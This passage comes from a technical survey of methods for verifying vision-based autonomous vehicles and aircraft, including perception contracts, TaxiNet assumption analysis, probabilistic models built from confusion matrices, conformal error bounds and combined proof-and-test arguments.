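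Astorga and colleagues argue that people would find it very hard to write such contracts by hand, because they would have to predict a network's errors in every region. The safety condition also has to allow for those errors. If the car must get closer to the centre line at every step, even a very accurate network will violate this condition when the car is nearly there. Astorga and colleagues therefore let the combined error vary freely as long as it stays below a threshold.

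They proved that the system is safe if the perception satisfies the contract in every state the system reaches and the model of the vehicle's motion covers everything the real vehicle can do. They tested the first assumption on images recorded from simulated drives and reported that the contracts generalised well. Such a test reveals more than watching whether the car stays in its lane, because an estimate that satisfies the contract is safe at every speed in the model, including speeds that were not driven.

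The solver approximates trigonometric functions, so the counterexamples it returned were sometimes pairs that the contract already excluded. If the solver found no genuine counterexample, the tool accepted the contract. Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, they have not proved correctness in these cases.

### Removing conditions until the proof succeeds

Perception may be reliable in good light and fail in glare, so a contract that covers both can be too loose to prove anything. Li and colleagues therefore search for a range of conditions in which a proof is possible. Their algorithm, DaRePC, works as follows:

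1. Sample states and environments, fit the centre of M(x) by regression, and choose the radius so that a set share of the estimates lies inside.
2. Compute an over-approximation of the states the system can reach if each estimate can be anything in M(x).
3. If all these states are safe, stop. If some are unsafe, divide the starting states into smaller sets, remove environments where the estimates are far from the truth, and repeat. If at some moment all of them are unsafe, report a counterexample.

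Hsieh and colleagues derive the radius of the error bound from the safety proof and then measure conformance. Li and colleagues set the conformance level first. They then check safety and exclude some environments whenever the check fails.

They applied the algorithm to a simulated aircraft approaching a runway from 2.3 kilometres away. A network finds landmarks on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must pass through a series of ever smaller boxes or abandon the landing. The researchers varied the brightness of the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2, where 1.0 is normal, and the sun's angle to the runway from −0.1 to 0.6 radians.

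After 12 rounds, the algorithm had removed many of the conditions with brightness below 0.6 or above 1.15. It had also removed a region of nearly normal brightness, from 0.95 to 1.1, with the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 radians, where glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the landmarks. At the same sun angles, brightness from 0.4 to 0.6 was acceptable because the sun compensated for the weak ambient light. Engineers could miss such combinations if they set a separate limit for each factor.

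Li and colleagues also applied the algorithm to a simulated drone that flies through a series of gates in varying fog and light. The conditions that remained were close to clear and bright.

| | Aircraft landing | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance on the samples used for fitting | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance during new simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs in the remaining conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
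| Unsafe runs in the removed conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The last two rows suggest that the algorithm separates good conditions from bad ones well. For a larger set of starting positions, the algorithm reported a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from the states and conditions it identified were unsafe.

The proof for the landing covers every flight in the remaining conditions, provided that every estimate satisfies the contract. The 30 new landings produced about 30,000 estimates, 410 of which violated the contract, or about 14 per landing. One landing left the set of states computed for the proof, although it stayed within the safety limits. For the drone, more than a quarter of the estimates used for fitting were outside the contract. The safe runs are evidence about the real perception software, but the proof does not extend their results to other flights. To cover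 occasional larger errors, a proof would have to use error probabilities instead of fixed sets.

Conformance also depends on how the researchers choose their samples. It was higher in the new runs than on the fitting data because the new runs visited different states and conditions, and it could be lower in real use. The formula for the margin of error assumes that the contract was fixed before the samples were drawn, but Li and colleagues fitted it to those same samples. With 40,000 samples for the landing, this probably makes little difference, but the new runs are a cleaner test because they were not used for fitting.

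*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends these contracts to prove that a system settles towards its intended behaviour as well as staying within safe limits. The paper applies them to automated landing, using both rendered and Google Earth images.

### From an estimate back to the true state

During operation, the machine has an estimate but doesn't know its true state, so it can't look up M(x). An inverse perception contract works in the other direction. For an estimate z, it gives the set of true states that could have produced it:

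M⁻¹(z) = { x : z lies in M(x) }.

Whenever the perception conforms to M, the true state lies in M⁻¹(z). For example, if the error is at most 0.25, an estimate of 1 means the true value lies between 0.75 and 1.25.

Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a small network to compute such a set for a quadcopter looking for its landing pad. The quadcopter estimates the pad's position from a printed marker in the camera image. The estimates are wrong mainly because the image lags behind the system that tracks the quadcopter's own position. The network takes the quadcopter's state and the estimate, and computes an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true position. It also penalises large ellipsoids, because one covering the whole room would always contain the pad but would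 be useless for locating it.

The quadcopter turns off its motors only if the ellipsoid fits inside a target box 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high. Otherwise, it flies to the near edge of the ellipsoid and measures again. Sun and colleagues proved that if the pad is inside the ellipsoid, the quadcopter turns off its motors within the permitted region around the pad. On test data, the pad was outside the ellipsoid in 0.19% of measurements.

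The driving, landing and racing studies used simulators, but Sun and colleagues flew a real quadcopter. It landed safely in all ten trials, but failed in nine out of ten when it relied on the first estimate alone. However, the contract holds only for the camera settings used in training. As Sun and colleagues increased the camera's delay, the error rate of the ellipsoids rose from 0.19% to 11.05%. There is also no guarantee that measuring again will give a smaller ellipsoid, so the quadcopter might never land.

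### Acting on the riskiest possible state

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses an inverse contract to correct a car's perception as it drives. From each estimate, the car computes a set of possible true states. It then selects the riskiest state and gives the controller the correct values for that state. If the car ahead might be 10 to 20 metres away, the controller acts as if it were 10 metres away.

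Miao and colleagues proved that this keeps the car safe under three assumptions:

- the true state is always in the computed set;
- the controller is safe when perception is perfect;
- any action that keeps a riskier state safe also keeps a less risky state safe.

The third assumption is plausible for braking, because braking hard enough to avoid a car 10 metres ahead also avoids one 20 metres ahead. It is less obvious for steering, because a sharp right turn that keeps a car at the left edge of the lane from leaving it might send a car already slightly right of centre over the right edge. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their risk measure by trial and error to satisfy this assumption, but do not prove that it holds for their car.

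A Bayesian neural network computes the set of possible states. Its weights are random, so repeated runs on the same estimate give different possible states. It was trained on 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates from three hours of simulated driving. On new test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

In the tests, a car had to stay in its lane and keep a safe distance from the car ahead, using LaneNet and the object detector YOLO. The researchers combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the real networks, the car left its lane or hit the car ahead in 45 scenarios, which were all those with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe (73%). On average, it made the drives only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so the car did not stay safe by constantly braking.

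In the logs of the other 12 scenarios, the true state was sometimes outside the computed set. The theorem's guarantee doesn't hold when this happens, and Miao and colleagues attribute the failures to it. But the results also depended strongly on the controller. The correction made all 15 foggy or rainy scenarios safe with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and only 6 of 15 with the third. Some controllers may have led the car into states that the inverse contract covered better, or they may have coped better with the same errors. The reported results don't distinguish between these explanations.

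## Generated assumptions and probabilistic contracts for perception

Engineers can write a perception contract without setting a limit on the estimation error. One way is to work out which estimates the controller can tolerate, which does not require looking at the network. Another is to measure how often the network makes each mistake and calculate how often those mistakes lead to an accident.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) is an early proposal for contracts around a perception network. In its example, a car must not enter an intersection when the traffic light turns red. The contract for the brakes and the car is that whenever the network outputs "red", the car stops within three seconds. For the network's contract, a clustering algorithm groups similar training images that have the same label. A solver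 then tries to prove that the network gives this label to every image within a certain distance of the group's centre. If a new image lies outside all the proved regions, a runtime monitor switches the car to a safe fallback.

The clustering had worked on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, where it produced 177 proved regions, though for 52 of them the proof ruled out only particular wrong answers. But those networks have five numerical inputs, and a camera image can have over a million. Most new images would probably fall outside every region, so the car would keep switching to its fallback. In 2023, Păsăreanu and colleagues added that the proposal had left open how the network's contract relates to the safety of the whole system. They therefore started from the system and derived what the network must do for the system to be safe.

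### The weakest assumption for a taxiing aircraft

The case study was TaxiNet, an experimental network that Boeing developed to keep an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses each camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the centreline's direction.

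Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the aircraft's position and heading into ranges. In the coarsest version, the aircraft is left of the centreline, centred (within 2.7 metres) or right of it, and it points left, straight ahead (within about 12 degrees) or right. The controller uses the estimated position and heading to turn left, go straight or turn right. The table shows where each command takes the aircraft in the model. "Unsafe" means that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

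| True state | Turn left | Go straight | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred, pointing straight | Left, pointing left | No change | Right, pointing right |
| Left, pointing left | Unsafe | Unsafe | Left, pointing straight |
| Left, pointing straight | Unsafe | No change | Centred, pointing right |
| Centred, pointing right | Centred, pointing straight | Right, pointing right | Unsafe |
| Right, pointing right | Right, pointing straight | Unsafe | Unsafe |
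| Right, pointing straight | Centred, pointing left | No change | Unsafe |
| Centred, pointing left | Unsafe | Left, pointing left | Centred, pointing straight |

The aircraft starts in the first row. The algorithm allows any estimates and finds the sequences of estimates that can end in an unsafe state. It also counts a state as unsafe if the aircraft's own motion could take it from there to an unsafe state before the next estimate arrives. Removing every sequence that can lead to an unsafe state leaves the weakest assumption.

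For example, when the aircraft is right of the centreline and pointing right, only a left turn is safe. The controller turns left for three of the nine possible estimates, so the assumption permits only those three: "right, pointing right", "right, pointing straight" and "centred, pointing right". In this state, TaxiNet's estimate may be off by one range in position or heading, but not both. When the aircraft is centred and pointing straight, the assumption permits all nine estimates, because the aircraft can recover from one wrong turn.

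Păsăreanu and colleagues proved that the modelled system is safe exactly when the camera and network satisfy this assumption. The proof uses no data about TaxiNet, so it also covers any network used in its place.

### Testing and monitoring with the assumption

Each row of the table can be used to test the network. An engineer takes an image whose true state is known and checks whether the assumption permits the network's estimate in that state. This is less strict than requiring the right answer, because it allows harmless mistakes. A network that passes for every possible image satisfies the whole assumption, although testing a finite set of images can't establish that. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses these conditions to help work out requirements for the network.

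The monitor has no access to the true state, so Păsăreanu and colleagues compute a second assumption over the estimates alone. It forbids any sequence of estimates that could lead to an unsafe state, regardless of the true states along the way. Such an assumption is generally stricter than the first, and for some systems it permits nothing. For the taxiing aircraft, it has seven states, one for each row of the table.

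The monitor starts in the first row and moves to another row whenever the estimates make the controller turn the aircraft. This works because the modelled aircraft always responds to a command in the same way, so its starting position and the commands determine its position. On a real taxiway, a gust could push the aircraft into a different row from the monitor's, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

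The assumption stays small when the ranges become finer. With 101 ranges for distance, the model of the controller and aircraft has 92,709 states, but the assumption has only 301 and took 82 seconds to compute. The monitor's main drawback is that it often interrupts the aircraft. With the error rates published for TaxiNet, the monitor has about an 8% chance of raising an alarm within the first two estimates. On longer runs this probability approaches 100%, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

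### Turning error rates into accident probabilities

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated how likely TaxiNet's mistakes are to cause an accident. They replaced the camera and the network with probabilities from a confusion matrix, which counts how often a network gives each answer for each true state. Their data were 11,108 images with known states. For the heading, the matrix gives these probabilities:

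| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

A second matrix covers the distance, now divided into five ranges. Overall, TaxiNet chose the right range for 70% of headings and 62% of distances. The probabilities from both matrices are combined with the controller and the aircraft's motion to form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

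When the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the controller steers straight if both estimates are correct, which has probability 0.842 × 0.675 = 0.568. It also steers straight for some wrong estimates, such as "right of the centreline, pointing left", which raises the total probability to 0.61. Otherwise, it wrongly steers right (0.27) or left (0.12). The multiplication assumes that errors in distance and heading are independent, which a joint confusion matrix would make unnecessary.

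The PRISM model checker adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in an unsafe state. For a horizon of 30 steps, this took less than 0.1 seconds, because the model's size depends on the number of possible estimates, not on the size of the network. The published probabilities imply that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within three movements in about 0.9% of runs, almost always on the right. In the model, a single wrong turn moves both the aircraft's distance and its heading into the next range, so this figure shouldn't be read as the risk for a real aircraft. Păsăreanu and colleagues plan to use finer ranges and to check the models in hardware simulations.

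They also measured the effect of a runtime guard. They used the Prophecy tool to find patterns of hidden values that predict an error of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image matches one of these patterns, the system discards it and takes another. It aborts after discarding ten images in a row. The guard accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 images. On those, TaxiNet's output was in the right range for 76% of headings and 66% of distances. With these probabilities, the chance of leaving the taxiway within three movements falls from 0.9% to about 0.4%.

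All these results treat the measured error rates as exact. To allow for sampling error, Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT, which converts the counts in the confusion matrix into a confidence interval for the probability of an accident. Within a two-hour limit, FACT could handle only three movements, the fewest in which the modelled aircraft can leave the taxiway. Even then, they had to exclude mistakes that never occurred in the data. For instance, TaxiNet never estimated "right" in the 2,101 images where the aircraft was pointing left, but the true rate of this mistake could still be about 0.14%. They could include such mistakes in only one case, and there the interval barely changed.

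### Separate models for bright and dark conditions

A single confusion matrix averages over very different conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) splits the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet chose the right heading range for 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. The paper builds a Markov chain for each condition, this time with joint confusion matrices for distance and heading. A scenario is 20 steps in one condition.

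Watson and colleagues summarise each scenario with a vector b and a matrix A. For each starting state, b gives the probability of an accident during the scenario, and A gives the probability of ending in each safe state. If one scenario follows another, the accident probabilities for the pair are

b₁ + A₁b₂.

Over two consecutive scenarios, the aircraft can have an accident in the first, or end the first in some safe state and have an accident in the second. Computing the summaries for TaxiNet took 80 seconds. Analyzing any sequence of scenarios then takes only a few matrix multiplications.

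The next table gives the worst-case probability of an accident over two scenarios. The aircraft starts on the centreline and pointing straight ahead with at least 90% probability, and otherwise starts in the worst possible state.

| Lighting | Accident probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Bright or dark at random at every step | 30.7% |

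The last row uses a single confusion matrix for all the images. Taxiing in bright light is about ten times safer than this row suggests, and taxiing in the dark is nearly twice as dangerous.

Often nobody knows in advance how the lighting will change. Watson and colleagues give a rule for this case. It needs a condition φ on the probabilities of the starting states, and a number ε, such that for every scenario:

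- if the starting probabilities satisfy φ, the probability of an accident is at most ε;
- if no accident happens, the probabilities of the final states satisfy φ again.

Then for any k scenarios in any order, the probability of an accident is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

φ is the interface condition at every cut between scenarios.

The paper's example has two safe states. A scenario that starts in state 1 ends in an accident with probability 20%, in state 1 with 60% and in state 2 with 20%. From state 2, the figures are 10%, 20% and 70%. Let φ require that neither state has a starting probability above 70%. The worst start is then 70% in state 1 and 30% in state 2, which gives an accident probability of 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 17%. (The paper gives 15%, which is too low for these numbers.) If there is no accident, the probability of ending in state 1 is between 37% and 58% for any start that φ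 allows, so φ holds again for the next scenario. The probability of an accident over two consecutive scenarios is therefore at most 1 − 0.83², or about 31%.

For TaxiNet, Watson and colleagues proved the rule's conditions with ε = 0.306 when the light can change arbitrarily between bright and dark. The bound is then 52% after two scenarios and 84% after five. If the light stays bright, a stricter φ allows ε = 0.01, and the bound after ten scenarios is under 10%. The true probabilities can be lower because the rule uses the worst case for every scenario.

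They also applied the method to a simulated car based on F1Tenth, a competition for small autonomous race cars. Each scenario is a straight, a left turn or a right turn, and a network estimates the car's position from 21 lidar beams. From a good start, the worst-case accident probability was 34% for four left turns in a row and 7% for four right turns. For straights, they proved a bound of zero for any number of segments. For arbitrary tracks, the smallest ε they found was 0.74 per segment, which is too high to be useful. Excluding left turns lowered it to 0.13, which still allows an accident probability of up to 75% over ten segments.

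These figures assume that the car always knows which type of segment it is in, whereas Ivanov and colleagues' proof for a similar car also covered cases where the car guesses wrong. Watson and colleagues advise taking the high probabilities "with a grain of salt", because the models are coarse. Comparisons between conditions are more useful, because a designer can use them to see which conditions to work on first, such as left turns or dark images.

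### Building in pessimism

A confusion matrix can make a system look safer than it is in two ways. The measured rates may be better than the true rates by chance, and a single rate for a range of distances may average out differences within it. If a detector finds 90% of obstacles between 20 and 30 metres away, it may find 95% at 20 metres and only 85% at 30. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces each probability with an interval wide enough to allow for both problems.

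Their example is a car with automatic emergency brakes that approaches a stationary obstacle. The car brakes only in steps where the detector reports the obstacle. They construct the model as follows:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. For each bin, count how often the detector finds the obstacle, and compute a confidence interval for the detection probability.
3. Fit a smooth curve to all the data, measure how much it rises or falls within the bin, and widen the interval by that amount at both ends.

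For example, if the detector finds the obstacle in 180 of 200 images in a bin, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 94%. If the curve changes by 5 percentage points within the bin, the final interval runs from 80% to 99%. By the union bound, an engineer with 20 bins needs 99.75% confidence in each interval to be 95% confident that all 20 are right.

PRISM then computes the lowest and highest probabilities of avoiding a collision that the intervals allow. Cleaveland and colleagues proved that the true probability lies in this range with the chosen confidence. They assume that the detection probability varies within each bin by no more than the fitted curve indicates. They can't prove this assumption for a real detector, but they report that it largely held in their case studies.

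They tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA with the object detector YOLO11. To build the model, they collected 181,000 images from 500 drives at constant speed. They then ran 500 drives with emergency braking, each starting 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of them, so the true collision probability was probably between 62% and 70%.

The range computed from the full method was consistent with this result for every bin width tested. An earlier method that uses the measured rates directly was wrong for every bin width, and confidence intervals without the extra widening worked only for small bins. The full method is safer, but wide bins need a lot of widening and give a very broad range, while narrow bins contain few images each and so have wide confidence intervals.

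### Errors that last for many frames

All these probabilistic models draw a new random estimate at every step, using only the current state and, for Watson and colleagues, the current condition. Given those, errors in different frames are independent. This doesn't hold for real video, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, and glare or a skid mark that causes an error in one will probably cause an error in the other.

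Suppose a car crashes only if the network misses an obstacle in three frames in a row, and the network misses obstacles in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the obstacle in any given three frames is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If all the misses come from glare that lasts for a whole drive, 10% of drives end in a crash. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases. Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. If a single miss causes a crash, the probability of a crash over ten frames is 65% with independent misses, but still 10% with persistent glare.

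The predicted abort rate for TaxiNet with its guard depends heavily on this assumption. The guard rejects about 18% of images, so if rejections were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be roughly 1 in 30 million. But if the guard rejects an image because of glare, it will probably reject the next nine as well, so the system would abort far more often than the model predicts.

Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis requires a fixed distribution of images and independently drawn samples, and they leave relaxing these assumptions to future work. Assumptions are not always stated this explicitly. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of guarantees for computer-controlled machines, found that many safety analyses implicitly assume accurate sensing.

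In the slides *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu answers the objection that the data may be unrepresentative by calling the method an average-case analysis and arguing that a system should be safe at least on average. Pasareanu also proposes using detectors for unfamiliar images as guards and sampling more carefully for rare events. The average-case reply doesn't settle the problem of persistent errors, though. In the glare example, the average chance of a crash over real drives is 10%, but the independent model puts it at 0.1% for any three frames.

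Separate scenarios remove part of the problem, because lighting is one of the things that persist. In Watson and colleagues' results, light that changed at random at every step gave 31%, while constant darkness gave 55%. Within a scenario, however, the probabilities of the estimates are still assumed to depend only on the lighting condition and the aircraft's range. A dirty lens or a worn centreline would need its own scenario and images.

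PRISM's lower bound lets the detection probability take any value in its interval at every step, so it remains valid if earlier misses make another miss more likely, as long as the probability stays inside the interval. Persistent glare could push the probability far below the interval. Dependence between frames can also make the intervals too narrow. Cleaveland and colleagues' 500 drives each supplied about nine images for every 5 metres of distance. If the nine images from a drive nearly always agree, they carry little more information than one, and the confidence intervals should be up to three times as wide.

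In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use each whole run as one sample, so only the runs have to be independent of one another. But their model of the system still draws new surroundings at every step. They also estimate whether the resulting intervals remain valid in a new environment.

The weakest assumption avoids the problem because it covers every sequence of estimates, including the same mistake a hundred times in a row. Reachability analysis with a bound on the perception error has the same advantage. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and Turnquist, 2025) uses reachability analysis with separate high-confidence bounds for different states of the system, because perception errors vary strongly with the state.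 These bounds were less pessimistic than those of earlier methods in two case studies. The reachable states then account for any pattern of errors within the bounds, however long an error lasts, but the statistical evidence has to support the bounds for every frame of a run.

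## What a perception contract certifies

Two perception contracts can have the same conformance rate, such as 99%, and support very different claims about safety. To compare them, we need to know:

- which states and surroundings the contract covers;
- whether it must always hold or may fail with some probability;
- whether that probability applies to one frame or a whole journey;
- what evidence shows that the real network satisfies it;
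- what happens after a bad estimate.

| Contract | Coverage | What must hold | Evidence about the network | After a bad estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping (Hsieh and colleagues) | Car near the lane centre, daylight or dawn | Every estimate lies in M(x) | At least 300 simulated images per cell; over 90% conform in some cells, very few in others | Proof no longer applies |
| Aircraft landing (Li and colleagues) | Final approach, in the light conditions that remain | Every estimate lies in M(x) | 98.6% of estimates in 30 new simulated landings | Proof no longer applies |
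| Quadcopter landing (Sun and colleagues) | Camera settings used in training | Every ellipsoid contains the landing pad | 99.8% of test measurements | Proof no longer applies |
| Taxiing, weakest assumption (Păsăreanu and colleagues) | All modelled states, any sequence of estimates | Every estimate is one the controller can tolerate | None needed for the proof; engineers can test each state | Monitor raises an alarm |
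| Taxiing, error rates (Păsăreanu and colleagues) | Conditions like those in 11,108 images | Each error has its measured probability per frame | The same images | Accident probability already includes it |
| Emergency braking (Cleaveland and colleagues) | Simulated approaches to an obstacle | Detection probability per frame lies in an interval | 181,000 images from 500 drives | Crash probability already includes it |

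The lane-keeping, landing and quadcopter proofs need every estimate to conform, but the evidence shows at best that most do.

### From frames to journeys

Suppose that 99% of a network's estimates conform to its contract and that a journey lasts 200 frames, or 20 seconds at ten frames per second. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 200 estimates conform is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

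If errors persist from frame to frame, as in the glare example, we can infer very little about journeys from the 99% figure. All the violations could fall in 1% of journeys, or every journey could contain exactly two. The union bound holds in both cases, but it guarantees nothing here because 200 per-frame failure rates of 1% add up to 200%.

The union bound guarantees that 99% of 200-frame journeys contain no violation if the failure rate per frame is at most 0.01/200 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. At exactly that rate, n independent frames would all conform with probability (1 − 0.00005)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 60,000. Engineers therefore need about 60,000 independent frames with no violations to support the claim with 95% confidence, or about 11 million if the journey lasts one hour.

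Frames from the same journey are not independent, so engineers would need a separate journey for each frame. Testing whole journeys is far easier. If 299 independent journeys contain no violation, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that at least 99% of journeys are free of violations, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. These journeys contain 59,800 frames, nearly the same number as before, but the frames within each journey may depend on each other in any way.

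### Conformal bounds

Engineers can also choose the probability first and let the data determine the size of the error bound. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for doing this. It takes N errors measured on labelled data, sorts them from smallest to largest, and uses the error at position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the bound, where the brackets mean rounding up. A new error stays within this bound with probability at least 1 − α. For example, with 99 errors and α = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest error. The new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the first 95 with probability 95%.

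This guarantee holds for a finite sample, any network and any distribution of errors, as long as the old and new errors are exchangeable. Errors are exchangeable if their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. This is true of errors from independent samples of the same source, but generally not of errors from successive frames of one drive. It also isn't true of errors from sunny and foggy days if fog makes the network less accurate.

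The guarantee also averages over the possible sets of calibration data, the labelled data that determine the bound. With 99 journeys and α = 0.01, the bound is the largest error on any of them. It covers 99% of new journeys on average, but the bound from one set of 99 independent journeys has a 37% chance of covering less than 99%. If the bound is the largest error from 299 journeys, that chance is 5%.

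For a run with T time steps, the simplest approach is to compute a bound for each step at level 1 − α/T and combine them using the union bound. With 200 steps and α = 0.01, getting finite bounds this way requires at least 19,999 calibration runs.

In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) instead divide the states into a few regions. They record the largest error in each region during each run, then use conformal prediction to turn these values into one bound per region. With M regions, each bound has level 1 − α/M, however many time steps there are, because the union bound is taken over regions. They prove that an entire run stays within the reachable sets computed from these bounds with probability at least 1 − α. Errors within a run can depend on each other, because each run contributes only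 its largest error in each region.

They tested the method on Mountain Car, a simulated benchmark in which a car with a weak engine must swing back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images, while the controller received the true speed. At 95% confidence for each 90-step run, the largest reachable set had size 0.115 with seven regions, 0.225 with an earlier method whose bounds vary over time, and 0.939 with a single bound for all states. Using seven regions took five times as long to compute as the earlier method, because the tool must analyse several cases whenever a reachable set overlaps more than one region.

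The 95% is an average over runs that start anywhere between −0.55 and −0.45, but the reported sizes are for runs that start between −0.51 and −0.49. Only a fifth of runs start in that narrower range, so up to 25% of them could leave the computed sets and the average would still be 95%.

The guarantee also requires calibration runs with the same controller, because another controller could take the car into different states. Waite and colleagues leave different controllers, and the move from simulation to a real machine, to future work. In a later version, Geng and colleagues let the confidence level differ between regions and add a small racing car with lidar, but they still assume the same controller.

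### Shields that allow for several states

Conformal prediction can also restrict a machine's actions. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), the network returns a set of possible states, and a shield allows an action only if its risk is acceptable in all of them. If an aircraft could be near either edge of a taxiway, the shield may allow no action, which leaves the aircraft stuck.

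Scarbro and colleagues trained the network on images from a simulated taxiway, with a small robot in place of the aircraft, and calculated the outcomes from the network's measured error rates. With the conformal shield, the robot was generally less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far than with a shield that uses a single estimate. But when the sets had to contain the true state with probability 99% or 99.5%, they became so large that the robot often got stuck and completed fewer runs than with the single-estimate shield.

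These probabilities apply to single images, and only if the calibration images resemble those the shielded robot sees. Scarbro and colleagues collected their images by placing the robot at random on the taxiway, whereas a shielded robot visits some states more often than others. They acknowledge that, because of this mismatch, they cannot guarantee safety even for single actions. They suggest collecting new calibration data with the shielded robot and repeating the process, but leave this and a guarantee for whole runs to future work.

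They do prove a bound on the risk over a whole run, assuming perfect perception. Suppose the shield allows an action only if the probability of later reaching an unsafe state, given the best possible choices from then on, is at most λ. If the machine never gets stuck, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. For the strictest limit in their experiments, λ = 0.1, this bound is 96% after 30 steps.

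### Checking a contract in a new environment

Calibration data from one environment may not represent another. Peper and colleagues propose a way to check whether a probabilistic contract still holds when the environment changes.

In the original environment, they divide the states into tiles and use counts to compute an interval for the probability of each estimate in each tile. Cleaveland and colleagues do much the same for ranges of distance. PRISM then finds the lowest probability of success, 1 − β, that these intervals allow.

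In the new environment, engineers collect labelled runs and estimate how likely the probabilities are to still lie in the old intervals. For each tile, the method starts with a uniform prior over all combinations of probabilities, updates it with the new counts, and draws many samples from the posterior. The tile's confidence is the share of samples that fit inside the old intervals.

The intended guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system succeeds in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. Wider intervals raise the confidence that the contract still holds, but they lower the guaranteed probability of success because they allow worse behaviour.

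Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that moves towards a target using noisy estimates of the target's position. In four datasets from the original environment, the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78, and the agent always reached the target. In ten environments with an added bias of 2.45 to 3 units, the confidence was 0, and the agent reached it in 2.5% to 50.5% of runs. These biases are large, since the agent only has to come within 2 units of the target. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller biases because the data did not show clearly whether the old safety bound still held.

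Each of these confidence values is the median over all tiles. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little data made the minimum unreliable. But their theorem requires all the intervals to hold at once, and the median isn't the confidence that they do. The method treats the tiles as independent, so their confidences multiply. Even if each of the 576 tiles had a confidence of 99.9%, the confidence that all the intervals hold would be 56%. The median can help detect a changed environment, but a median of 0.78 does not mean that the safety bound holds with 78% confidence.

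### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

Most systems have some parts that engineers can prove correct and others that they can only test. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs and test results in one assume-guarantee argument. The tool extends Scenic, a programming language for describing random scenes and running them in a simulator.

In ScenicProver, an engineer declares each component's inputs and outputs, along with its sensor readings and its actions on the world. Contracts are formulas about how these values change over time. One contract for a car's controller, for example, requires that whenever the next measured distance falls below a threshold, the next command is to brake fully. An engineer can support a contract in three ways:

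- a proof in Lean, which gives probability 1;
- simulated runs, which give a lower bound on the probability at a chosen confidence level;
- an explicit assumption, with a probability and confidence that the engineer supplies.

If two contracts hold with probability at least p₁ and p₂, then by the union bound both hold in the same run with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. If the evidence for the two contracts is independent, the confidence in this combined bound is the product of their confidence levels.

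In the case study, a car with automatic emergency brakes must stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front. Three sensors measure the distance, and the system uses the middle value.

| Part | Contract | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Error at most 0.1 metres if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide | Assumed |
| Laser | Error at most 0.1 metres without rain or snow | Assumed |
| Middle value | The filter returns the median of the three readings | Lean proof |
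| Perception in other conditions | Error at most 0.1 metres | Simulated runs |
| Controller | Brake fully below the threshold distance | Lean proof |
| Brakes | Full braking slows the car by a set amount | Assumed, with probability 99% |

When the radar and laser are both accurate, the middle value is accurate too, whatever the camera reports. This argument covers 35% of the simulated conditions, so Vin and colleagues could spend all their testing time on the other 65%. After eight hours, they had a lower bound of 95.59% for perception. Combining it with the 99% for the brakes gives

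95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%

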